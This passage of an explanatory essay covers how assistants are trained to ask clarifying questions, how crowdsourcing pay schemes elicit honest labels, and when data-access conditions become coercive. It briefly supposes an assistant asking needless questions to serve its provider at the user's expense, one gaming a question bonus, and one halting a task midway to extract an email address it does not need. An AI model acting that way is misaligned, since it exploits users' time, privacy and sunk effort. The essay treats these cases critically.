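| The same, plus a bonus for asking at the right time | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the information gain | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

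A model fine-tuned on about 1,300 conversations containing clarifying questions still never asked one. Rewarding only the final answer hardly changed that, because a model that never asks during training never gets rewarded for the better answers that asking would have led to. Adding a bonus to the reward gets the model to ask. The bonus adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. It also subtracts 0.3 if the model asks about a clear query, and adds nothing if the model answers a clear query directly.

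Even the best version asks many needless questions. About 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 typical queries, the model would question roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would go to people who had already been clear. When most requests are clear, most of an assistant's questions will be worth answering only if it very rarely questions a clear request.

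Other parts of training favour guessing. When human raters compare a finished answer with a question, they don't see the better answer the question might have led to. *Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes "blind self-thinking", in which a model reasons at length from a premise it should have checked. More thinking time doesn't fix this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini above its low setting, the model asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra effort to improve its answer.

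Rewards for good questions can push too far the other way. Chen and colleagues add a bonus if the final answer is correct, and scale it by how helpful another model judges the questions to be and by

(5 − n) / (5 − 1)

where n is the number of times the model asked and 5 is the maximum. One question keeps the whole bonus, two keep three quarters of it and five keep none. This discourages long interrogations, but as the formula stands, a correct answer with no question earns no bonus at all. A model can therefore gain by asking one question about a perfectly clear request, unless the judge reliably marks that question as useless.

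A judge's approval is a weak safeguard against unhelpful questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small question-asking model to agents that serve simulated shop and airline customers. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. Training it to score well with a judge of question quality lowered the success rate to 13.2%. Training it on information gain raised the rate to 17.8%, with 1.3 questions per task.

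Deng and colleagues also had to make their simulated customers stricter, because a customer who reveals everything in response to any question teaches the model that vague questions work. Real users reveal less, and they also misread questions, lose patience and leave. Most experiments in this field train or test on simulated people who do none of this, so their results are better evidence about which questions can elicit a fact than about how many questions a person will tolerate.

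### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by Cosmic, a software company, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

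*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. Baumann and colleagues call the gap between the 3% figure and Anthropic's rate surprising. Part of the gap may arise because the 3% covers all tasks, while Anthropic's rate is for the hardest ones. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, and may write fuller instructions than most.

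The gap between 3% and 46% does not prove that the agent should have asked more. If a question could prevent all of those corrections, it would be worth asking whenever a correction was more than about twice as much trouble for the user as a question. But many corrections concern bugs that no question would have revealed, and some take only a few words. To settle the matter, someone would have to sort the corrections by whether the user could have supplied the missing information beforehand.

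In Anthropic's data, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to ask for approval. An agent that lacks a password it needs often has to ask for it or give up. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

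### What belongs in the cost of asking

The worked example set the cost of a question at 5 but did not specify who bears it. In the formulation by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the cost covers both the user's effort in reading and answering and the harm of a wrong action, and users can set it themselves. That works when the same person gives the task, answers the questions and lives with the result.

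Suppose instead that the assistant sends its Portland question to ten of the user's colleagues. If each of them loses 5, they lose 50 in total to save the user 20, but an assistant that counts only its user's time would ignore that loss. A milder version of the problem arises when a company provides an assistant for its staff, because the employer gains from fewer mistakes while the employees deal with the interruptions.

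The loss of privacy is harder to measure than the loss of time. Answering "Oregon or Maine?" reveals only what the ticket will reveal anyway. Asking "What is the trip for?" might settle the destination just as well, but the answer could be a hospital appointment. If keeping the appointment private is worth 30 to the user, the broader question loses the user 35 in all and saves 20. The assistant can't know how much the user values that privacy before it asks. Users may not know either, since the harm depends on who reads the answer, how long the company keeps it and what else the company can link to them. The answer may also be about someone else, such as a travelling companion, who has no say in whether the user gives it.

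One response is to estimate how much people mind a question from their behavior, such as which questions they skip. But people answer for many reasons. Those who taught the robot Simon answered the largest share of its questions under the arrangement that left some of them feeling bombarded. A more cautious approach treats privacy as a limit. The assistant considers the questions that would settle what to do and picks the one that reveals the least. If even that reveals too much, it states an assumption or lets the user choose from a list. This approach doesn't require an exact measure of how much people mind, but someone still has to decide what counts as too much.

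The result also depends on who estimates these values. Suppose the answer is worth 4 to the assistant's provider, which can use it for training or advertising. With the refundable ticket, the answer saves the user 2 but the question imposes a burden of 5, so the assistant should not ask. If the provider's gain counts too, the benefit becomes 6 and the assistant asks, leaving the user 3 worse off. Setting the burden at 1 instead of 5 has the same effect, and the user sees only a polite question about Portland. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, since a model trained to maximise information gain without accounting for the user's time will also learn to ask such questions.

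A company that advertises how long its agent works unattended has the opposite incentive, to make the agent too reluctant to ask. The agent will then guess without telling its users. Either bias would be easier to detect if companies published how often their assistants ask questions and how often the answers changed what the assistants did.

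## Paying for honest work in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing means splitting a job into small tasks and offering them online to anyone who wants the work. The people and organisations that post the tasks are called requesters, and the best-known marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Workers who label posts for a few cents each often get paid the same whether their labels are right or wrong, so they have less reason to answer truthfully than a user who is telling an assistant which Portland to book a ticket to.

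Suppose a requester pays workers to label which of 10,000 social media posts are harmful. It cannot watch them read, and it can check a label only by reading the post itself. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that checking every answer would be as much work as doing the tasks. The requester is therefore paying workers for effort it can't see and for honest reports of what they find. Even a worker who reads a post carefully and finds it harmful may label it harmless because that seems the safer answer.

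### The usual tools

The simplest arrangement is a piece rate, a fixed payment for each finished item. It makes the total cost predictable, but the fastest workers earn the most per hour. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Compensation of Crowdsourcing Work*, examined three surveys that paid everyone a flat amount based on the estimated completion time. They found that 23.5% of the workers took so long that they earned less than the intended hourly wage, and some of them may have been slow because they were careful.

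The requester may not know what rate the worker sees. *The Dark Side of Recruitment in Crowdsourcing* (Xie, Maddalena and colleagues, 2023) reports that the marketplace Figure Eight recruited workers through outside companies, which took a commission that varied over time and that requesters could not see when they launched a task.

A bonus for accuracy gives workers a reason to slow down, provided the requester can measure accuracy. One way to measure it is to mix in test questions whose answers the requester already knows and that workers can't tell apart from the rest. An entrance exam is weaker, because people who work hard to pass it may stop once they are in. The test questions also need a balance of answers. If 10% of the test posts are harmful, a worker who marks everything harmless scores 90% without reading them, but with equal numbers of each kind, that worker scores only 50%.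 The requester's own answers also have to be right. The two radiologists whose tumour outlines overlapped by only about half would each fail a test based on the other's work.

If nobody knows the answers, the requester can give each post to several workers and accept the majority label. When three workers each have an 80% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, for three times the price. On a tricky post that each worker has only a 40% chance of getting right, the majority is right just 35% of the time. When the majority is wrong, paying only the workers who agree with it penalises those who understood the post.

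Requesters can also refuse to pay. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that requesters on MTurk could at the time reject a piece of work, which left the worker unpaid and lowered their approval rating. This rating was the share of a worker's submissions that requesters had accepted, and requesters could restrict a task to workers with a high enough rating.

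If the cut-off is 98%, each rejection takes 49 approvals to offset. Someone with 10,000 approved submissions will barely notice one rejection, but a newcomer with two rejections in their first 50 tasks is at 96% and needs 50 approvals in a row, from requesters with a lower cut-off, to get back to 98%. Requesters' mistakes also count against the worker's rating, and a requester who approves everything makes ratings less informative for everyone else.

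### Does higher pay buy better work?

Mason and Watts ran the classic experiment on whether higher pay improves crowdsourced work in 2009. Workers put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order, and could do as many sets as they liked. Those on higher rates did more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt better paid than the others. The Pennsylvania Gazette, reporting a talk by Watts, describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe it as a fixed payment per task. If so, the result is unsurprising, because a worker on a fixed rate earns most by doing the minimum acceptable work and moving on to the next task.

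Ho and colleagues later found a case in which higher pay did improve quality. They had 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some workers also got an unconditional extra dollar, and others got the dollar only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Each of these two groups found about 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus.

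The experiment also showed why the unconditional dollar might help. The researchers told half the workers that finding a single error would guarantee their base pay. Without a bonus, workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Among workers who could earn the dollar for accuracy, the guarantee made no significant difference. MTurk workers probably try hard partly because they fear rejection, and a larger payment gives them more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that extra money had less effect in earlier experiments because the tasks were easy or the instructions had already made clear what would count as acceptable.

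Bonuses don't always improve quality. Ho and colleagues tried four kinds of task, and bonuses improved quality only on those where workers who spent longer did better. A bonus can also be too small to notice, or already so large that increasing it doesn't help. Yin and colleagues paid a base rate of 1 cent for clicking a button quickly or spotting five differences between two pictures, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for doing it well. The size of the bonus made no difference to quality, possibly because even the smallest, at four times the base rate, was enough to get everyone's full effort.

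Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. From the first pair of pictures to the second, the number of differences workers found, out of five, fell by about 0.75 more among those whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 than among those who stayed at 32. Yin and colleagues suggest that requesters could exploit this effect when designing a series of tasks. A requester that started with a low bonus to make an ordinary one feel generous would get more effort for the same money, though workers who noticed the plan might resent it.

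### Paying for agreement with a peer

Accuracy bonuses are hard to use when there are no known answers to check against. Peer prediction methods instead pay a worker according to how their report relates to someone else's. The difficulty is doing this without rewarding people for giving the most common answer.

Suppose workers report 10% of posts as harmful, and one worker reads a post that seems harmful. Opinions differ about such posts, so the worker sees only a 0.4 probability that another worker will agree. If the requester pays 1 point for matching the other worker's report, "harmful" earns an average of 0.4 points and "harmless" earns 0.6, so the worker is paid more for lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. The buyer still expects the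 next buyer to be happy, so would not report the bad experience if the reward were for agreeing.

One remedy is to pay more for matching on a rare label:

payment for a match on label x = 1 / (share of reports that are x)

A match on "harmful" now earns 1 / 0.1 = 10 points, and a match on "harmless" earns 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. A worker who saw a harmful post expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 points for reporting it and 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67 for lying. A worker who saw a harmless post also does better by reporting honestly. By the same figures, the probability that a peer calls that post harmful is about 0.07, so the worker expects 1.04 points for "harmless" and 0.67 for "harmful".

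*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) develops this idea into a payment scheme for sensor readings, reviews and crowdsourced tasks. The scheme works only if the label a worker actually saw is the one whose probability has risen by the largest factor. For "harmful", that factor is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. With two labels, the condition holds whenever seeing a label makes it more likely that a peer saw the same one. With more labels, it can fail. If a post that looks like harassment raises the expected chance of a "harassment" report from 10% to 40%, but the chance of a "hate speech" report from 2% to 10%, then reporting "hate speech" pays 5 points, while truthfully reporting "harassment" pays 4.

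The payment also has to cover the effort of reading. A worker who guesses without reading earns an average of 1 point per post whichever label they choose, while one who reads every post and reports honestly averages 1.33. Only the extra third of a point rewards reading, so if a worker values the effort of reading a post at 2 cents, a point must be worth at least 6 cents. The requester then pays an average of at least 8 cents per post for honest work.

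Miller and colleagues had earlier solved the problem with a scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for stating their true beliefs. The requester turns the worker's report into a forecast of a second worker's report, then scores the forecast. With the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the second worker reported. The worker who saw a harmful post expects:

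- if honest: 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 = −0.67
- if lying: 0.4 ln 0.067 + 0.6 ln 0.933 = −1.12

The requester can add a constant so that nobody loses money, and multiply the scores until reading is worth the effort. The worker doesn't need to calculate anything, but the requester has to know all these probabilities in advance or estimate them from past ratings.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gets round this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The main part of the score is

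ln (share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 20% of people call a post harmful and the average prediction was 10%, everyone who said "harmful" gets ln 2, or about 0.69. Those who said "harmless" get ln (0.8 / 0.9), or about −0.12. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the post harmful will expect that view to be more common than the others predict, and will therefore expect it to score well. Prelec's guarantee depends on having a very large number of respondents, which is a serious drawback when each extra label costs money.

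There is some evidence that the method changes behaviour. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies that asked people which brands and scientific terms they recognised from lists where a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised false claims of recognition, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentives on MTurk. According to an excerpt in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers performed best, each adding almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08.

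The penalty for disagreement did as well as the truth serum, even though in theory it rewards conformity. The penalty probably does little harm when most people who try will reach the same answer. Both schemes may also have worked partly because they got workers to think about how others would answer, regardless of the formula used.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if all the other workers are honest, no worker gains by behaving differently. But there are other equilibria. If every worker labels every post "harmful", every pair matches and each report earns 10 points. The payment falls as the requester updates the label's frequency, but until it does, the workers earn far more than honest ones without learning anything about the posts.

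Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this reward by using each worker's reports on several posts:

reward = agreement on the shared post − agreement expected from the workers' other reports

The first term is 1 if the two workers agree and 0 if they don't. The second term, which is deducted, is f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g), where f and g are the shares of other posts that each worker labelled harmful. This is how often they would agree if they chose labels at random in those proportions. If everyone reports "harmful" for every post, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If two workers each flag 10% of posts at random, they agree 82% of the time and the deduction is 0.82, so the average reward is also zero.

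The worker who saw a harmful post does better by reporting it honestly, even though "harmless" is the more likely match, because each report also affects the deduction on another post. Reporting "harmful" earns an expected 0.4 and adds 0.1 to the deduction, a net gain of 0.3. Reporting "harmless" earns an expected 0.6 but adds 0.9 to the deduction, a net loss of 0.3.

The table shows the average points per post when everyone follows the same strategy and the requester still uses the original 10% frequency.

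| What all the workers do | Plain agreement | 1 / frequency | Dasgupta and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each post and report honestly | 0.88 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Always report "harmless" | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Always report "harmful" | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Flag only posts with a swear word (10% of posts) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) identifies the weakness shown in the last row, which affects the whole family of methods. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium, but they assume that workers have only one source of information about each post. Workers can also see superficial clues, such as a swear word or the length of an essay. If they all use the same clue, they agree perfectly about which posts to flag, and earn three times as much as honest readers. Gao and colleagues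 prove that no general-purpose rule based only on workers' reports can guarantee that honesty pays best, because it can't distinguish the information the requester wants from any other pattern that workers share. Some of the experiments they review found that people reported truthfully, and one found that they colluded.

Gao and colleagues propose random spot checks instead. A trusted person labels a few posts, and workers earn more on those posts if they agree with that person and get a fixed payment for the rest. A worker then has a reason to be honest whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues show that spot checks alone need fewer trusted labels than the same checks combined with peer prediction, provided the peer-prediction method meets a condition that all the applicable methods they know of meet. Dasgupta and Ghosh regard random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate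 people. The cost depends mainly on the size of the reward for each checked post. If a trusted person checks one post in 20, that reward has to be 20 times as large as it would be if every post were checked to give the same incentive, so a worker who labels only a few posts may earn a lot extra or nothing extra by luck.

### Workers who let AI answer

Workers can get a shared clue to almost any question from a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that as many as 40% of MTurk workers on a text-summarising task had used a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason for a new payment rule. The estimate covers one kind of task in the first year after ChatGPT's release, so we can't infer from it how common the practice is now.

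People's own answers matter most when the question is what people think, as in judging which messages are offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. A requester that only wanted accuracy might be happy with AI answers, which may be more accurate than a tired worker's, but it could buy them from the AI company for less than it pays workers.

The usual tools are poor at catching workers who copy a chatbot's labels. Software that detects AI writing looks for patterns in text, and a click on "harmful" contains no text. A chatbot will also pass most hidden tests that have clear answers. If three out of five workers copy the same chatbot, its label always wins the majority vote, and the requester mistakes the chatbot's opinion for a consensus among workers. The multi-task rule doesn't help either. If the chatbot flags 10% of posts, workers who copy it earn the same 0.18 as those who look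 for swear words.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester also have a language model label the posts, then pay workers for agreement beyond what the model's labels explain. Among the posts that the model labels harmless, a worker gains a point for agreeing with a peer about one post, and loses a point if the worker's answer to it matches the peer's answer to a different one. Two workers who copied the model agree in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Two careful readers who both notice a veiled threat that the model missed agree more often about the same post than about different ones, so their scores are positive.

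Tests on two collections of subjective labels and five language models partly supported the approach. After allowing for the requester's AI labels, careful human answers had more in common with each other than AI answers did, provided the requester and the workers used the same model. This is enough to catch people who answer some questions themselves and copy or guess the rest, but not to stop someone who reads the post, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to report that or their own. The tests also used simulated cheating workers, and real ones may choose a model the requester hasn't tried.

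An honest worker who reads every post and happens to agree with the model each time adds nothing beyond the model's labels, and so scores zero, the same as someone who copied them. A low score may be a good reason to withhold a bonus for original judgement, but it is weak evidence of cheating. A requester that rejected work because of a low score would sometimes refuse to pay people who had done exactly what it asked.

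### When quality control becomes illegitimate pressure

All these tools put pressure on workers, in the neutral sense of the word, and a requester needs some of them to get useful work. They become harder to defend when they shift the requester's risks onto workers instead of rewarding care.

Some requesters reject work without giving a reason. A requester buying 10,000 labels at a few cents each can't write personally to everyone who did badly, and an explanation may reveal which questions were tests. The proofreading experiment also suggests that some people try less hard when their pay is safe. But a worker whose labels are rejected goes unpaid, while the requester can still keep the labels. Xie and colleagues list malice, badly designed tasks and error-prone checking among the causes of non-payment, and a worker who gets no explanation can't tell which one applies. Asking may not help,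 since about half of messages to requesters go unanswered, according to Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, an undated guide from a site where workers review requesters.

The workers have the stronger argument. The threat of rejection improves work only if workers know how to avoid it. A requester can state the standard in advance, show a rejected worker one test question they got wrong, and then stop using that question. It can also automatically send a reason, such as "you labelled 40 posts in 20 seconds", with almost no extra work. The threat may not be necessary, since guaranteed base pay did no measurable harm in the proofreading experiment when workers could earn a bonus for meeting a clear standard, though the requester does have to pay the bonus.

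Unpaid tests are harder to judge. They protect the requester from paying people who can't do the job, and employers don't usually pay applicants for an interview. But an interview may lead to years of work, and an online test may lead to only half an hour. Suppose a 30-minute job pays $6, or $12 an hour, and requires a 10-minute unpaid test. Someone who passes earns $9 an hour once the test is included. If half the people who take the test pass, the average across all of them is $7.20 an hour. Turkopticon counts such tests among many unpaid demands on workers' time, along with searching for tasks and checking requesters' reputations.

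A short unpaid test seems fair if passing it gives access to a long run of work, especially if the requester publishes the pass rate. But an unpaid test made of real, unlabelled posts is free labour. Paid test questions hidden in the job avoid unpaid work and measure effort throughout, though the requester also pays some people who turn out to be unsuitable.

Approval ratings have a much wider reach, because one requester's decision affects a worker's chances with all the others. Requesters defend the ratings by saying that they hire thousands of strangers without interviews and need some record of past work. Good workers benefit too if the rating keeps out people who click at random. However, Xie and colleagues note that requesters can usually see a worker's record, while most platforms don't show workers how often a requester rejects work. Turkopticon adds that requesters who demand a high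 rating should pay more, as employers do for experience.

The size of the penalty also bears little relation to the mistake. If a faulty checking program rejects 300 of a worker's 10,000 submissions, their rating falls to 97%, and they need 5,000 more approvals to meet a 98% cut-off. A platform could reduce the harm while keeping most of the information in the rating by letting old rejections expire, limiting how far one requester can lower a rating, and leaving out rejections that a worker successfully challenges.

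Requesters also have a reason to want this, because workers who fear for their ratings may label less honestly. Under plain agreement, the worker who saw a harmful post and expected a peer to disagree could gain 0.2 points by lying. If disagreeing with the majority can also bring a rejection that shuts the worker out of other requesters' jobs, the worker has much more to lose by answering truthfully, and the requester is more likely to receive a label that the worker doesn't believe.

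## Offers, threats and access that depends on giving data

Workers lose pay when a requester rejects their labels, and people who refuse a request for data may lose an account, a feature or a job. An access condition is a rule that a person gets or keeps a service, account or job only by supplying data or work, such as "share your chats or stop using the assistant". Some access conditions are ordinary bargains, and others are closer to extortion. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell the two apart, mostly using examples of robbers, slave owners and factory bosses. European regulators now face much the same question about online services.

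### What makes a proposal a threat

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on the subject, simplifies Nozick's definition a little. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
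4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose a company tells a user that it will delete her account unless she shares her chats, so that A is keeping the chats private. If she believes the company and shares them to save the account, all six conditions hold. If she ignores the message, condition 5 fails, and by Nozick's definition the company has only attempted coercion. This definition is useful for deciding whether she really agreed, but less useful for judging the company, which treated her exactly as it treated the users who gave in.

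A baker who sells bread also meets the conditions. The baker wants customers to pay, makes clear that anyone who doesn't will get no bread, and means it, and customers pay so as not to go without. Every ordinary sale works this way, so we need something outside the proposal to tell offers from threats. Most philosophers use a baseline, which is the situation the person would be in, or has a right to be in, if nobody had made the proposal. A proposal is an offer if the person would be made better off than the baseline for complying, and a threat if they would be made worse off than the baseline for refusing.

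A proposal is a threat if the outcome the person likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is making an offer, because people who don't pay the agent normally get no holiday. The same words can be either, so "your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be an offer from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

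A threat can also be too small to coerce anyone. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, expresses this as a minimum gap, n, between the value to the person of giving in and the value of holding out:

u(complying and escaping the penalty) − u(refusing and suffering it) ≥ n

The gap is enormous when an armed robber demands money. It is negative when someone says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", because losing the money is worse than having tied shoelaces. Zimmerman is unsure about a case where someone threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless they are given $199, and doubts that anyone can set n precisely.

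### What would have happened, or what the person has a right to

Nozick's best-known example shows why the choice of baseline matters. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer on a predictive baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise, because the slave gains by doing the task. It is a threat on a moral baseline, which is what the slave has a right to, because nobody may beat or own him, and most readers see it as a threat.

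Another of Nozick's examples supports using the expected baseline instead of the moral one. A drug dealer has always sold an addict a dose for $20 and now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. If morality requires the dealer to supply nothing, as Zimmerman supposes, the demand is an offer on the moral baseline. Nozick thinks it is a threat, because the addict expected the usual deal. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. That is the moral baseline for the slave, who prefers a life without beatings, and the expected baseline for the addict, who prefers the usual $20 deal.

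Under this rule, any new condition on a free service would count as a threat, because users would always prefer to keep the old terms. Zimmerman reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that comparing proposals with what a seller normally does turns every price rise into a threat. A lecture handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), applies the complaint to the drug dealer. If a shop raises the price of bread, it may be making a bad or unfair offer, but surely not a threat.

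Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, keeps to a moral baseline and adds a second test. A proposal is a threat if the proposer will respond to refusal by leaving the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. It coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. In debates about data, coercion is usually defined in a similar way, as getting someone to comply by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative.

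Zimmerman objects that a moral baseline makes the idea of coercion nearly useless. Socialists and free-market liberals have long argued over whether bosses coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on rights, they must first settle whether the boss wrongs the worker, and calling it coercion then adds nothing. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that the moral view has trouble explaining. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, though the threat is legitimate.

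For data requests, though, we usually want to know whether a person's "yes" gives the company permission. Kiener notes that people who define coercion without reference to morality often admit they can't directly explain when it makes consent invalid. The moral baseline is more useful here, provided someone specifies what users and workers have a right to. It needn't be the only baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several were useful, depending on what the accusation of coercion was about.

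### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman thinks some offers are coercive, and illustrates this with an island that has two factories, both offering terrible jobs. Factory owner A kidnaps a worker from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a job that will keep him from starving. Owner B, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. The worker is better off with either job than on the beach, so both proposals are offers. Both owners exploit him, meaning they take unfair advantage of him even though he consents and gains. But Zimmerman argues that only A coerces him, because A is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland.

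In Zimmerman's view, an offer is coercive only if the proposer actively prevents the person from being in a feasible situation they would strongly prefer. Someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to the sick at an outrageous price coerces them, but someone who owns the only supply left after an accident and charges the same price only exploits them.

Joel Feinberg went further, with the example of a millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did nothing to cause the illness or her poverty, but Feinberg considers the offer coercive because she has no acceptable way to refuse. On his view, coercion depends on how much pressure the person feels. The Stanford entry points out the drawback that an extremely tempting offer could then coerce, and so could a trivial threat to someone with a strange enough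 phobia.

The disagreement is partly about words, since everyone can condemn the millionaire and factory owner B as exploiters. Zimmerman's distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Owner B should pay more, but owner A should first let the worker leave. A company that stops users from taking their files to a rival has started to resemble A, while one that simply has a better chatbot resembles B at worst.

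### Five demands for data

The table applies both baselines to five access conditions.

| Demand | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what the person has a right to |
|---|---|---|
| A new free chatbot trains on its users' chats | Offer | Offer |
| An existing chatbot will close the accounts of users who won't share their chats | Threat | Threat if the company sold or promised continued access, otherwise an offer on new terms |
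| A platform holds back earned pay until the worker scans their face | Threat, unless workers already expected the rule | Threat, unless the platform can't safely pay without the scan |
| An assistant stops halfway through a task until the user gives an email address it doesn't need | Threat | Threat, if the task began with no such condition |
| An employer requires staff to let it record their work to train AI | Threat to current staff, offer to applicants | Depends on the contract, the law and what the recording captures |

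Nobody has a right to a new chatbot, and a person who turns it down is no worse off than before. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve (2022), in *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?*, reason similarly about Grindr, a social network for LGBT people that gave access only to users who accepted almost unlimited resale of their data. They don't call this coercion, because going without Grindr would not have left anyone with less than they had a right to. They still think it was wrong, because Grindr could have offered much better options and users had few alternatives. A chatbot company with many rivals is easier to defend, but people also type in information about friends, patients and colleagues who haven't agreed to share it.

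When an existing chatbot changes its terms to require users' data, whether the change is fair depends a lot on what the company said earlier. A user who paid for a year in advance, or who signed up because the company promised never to train on chats, has a claim to what she was sold. A user of a free service that could close tomorrow has a weaker claim. But she has a right to her old chats and files, because she wrote them under the old terms. If the company won't let her export them, it is using them as leverage. If it gives her a few months' notice and a working export button, the demand is much more like a shop changing its price for bread.

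Earned pay is the clearest case. Suppose a data worker has labelled $200 worth of posts, and the platform then asks for a face scan before it will pay. Zimmerman discusses a man who has owed money for so long that the lender has given up hope of getting it back. The man then offers to repay it if the lender performs a disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with what the lender now expects, but Zimmerman still counts it as coercive because the debtor is the one keeping the money from the lender. For the same reason, a platform can't excuse itself by withholding pay so often that workers stop expecting to be paid.

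The platform may reply that it has to check that it is paying the person who did the work. That justifies an identity check, but the check is better done before the work starts, when a worker can refuse without losing pay for finished work. It also doesn't explain why the platform needs a face scan if a bank account and an ID card would do. And if the platform keeps the scan to train a face-recognition model, it is collecting data for a purpose unrelated to the payment.

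The assistant that stops halfway through a task to ask for an email address the task doesn't require shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a user has spent an hour working with it to format the references in her thesis. Giving up her address is worth −5 to her, because of spam and lost privacy, and starting again elsewhere is worth −60. In Zimmerman's formula, the gap between complying and refusing is −5 − (−60) = 55, so she hands over the address. If the assistant had asked at the beginning, when switching to a rival was worth only −1, the gap would have been −5 − (−1) = −4, and she would have left.

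This is a threat on either baseline, but it is rarely coercion. Redoing an hour's work is annoying, but most people could bear it, except perhaps twenty minutes before a deadline. A demand can still be a shabby way to treat someone even if it isn't coercive. If the assistant needed the address to deliver a large finished file, the request would be reasonable, but the assistant should still have made it at the start.

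In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that records what its employees type and click to train its AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), citing BBC coverage, reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, and that the company then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Meta said that agents meant to use computers for people have to learn from real examples of people using them, and that it would not use the data for anything else. *Кожен ваш клік може навчати штучний інтелект* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian article drawing on the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, adds that records of real office work are valuable because language models have already used up most of the good public text. It also notes that the resulting system may one day do the same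 job as the people it learned from.

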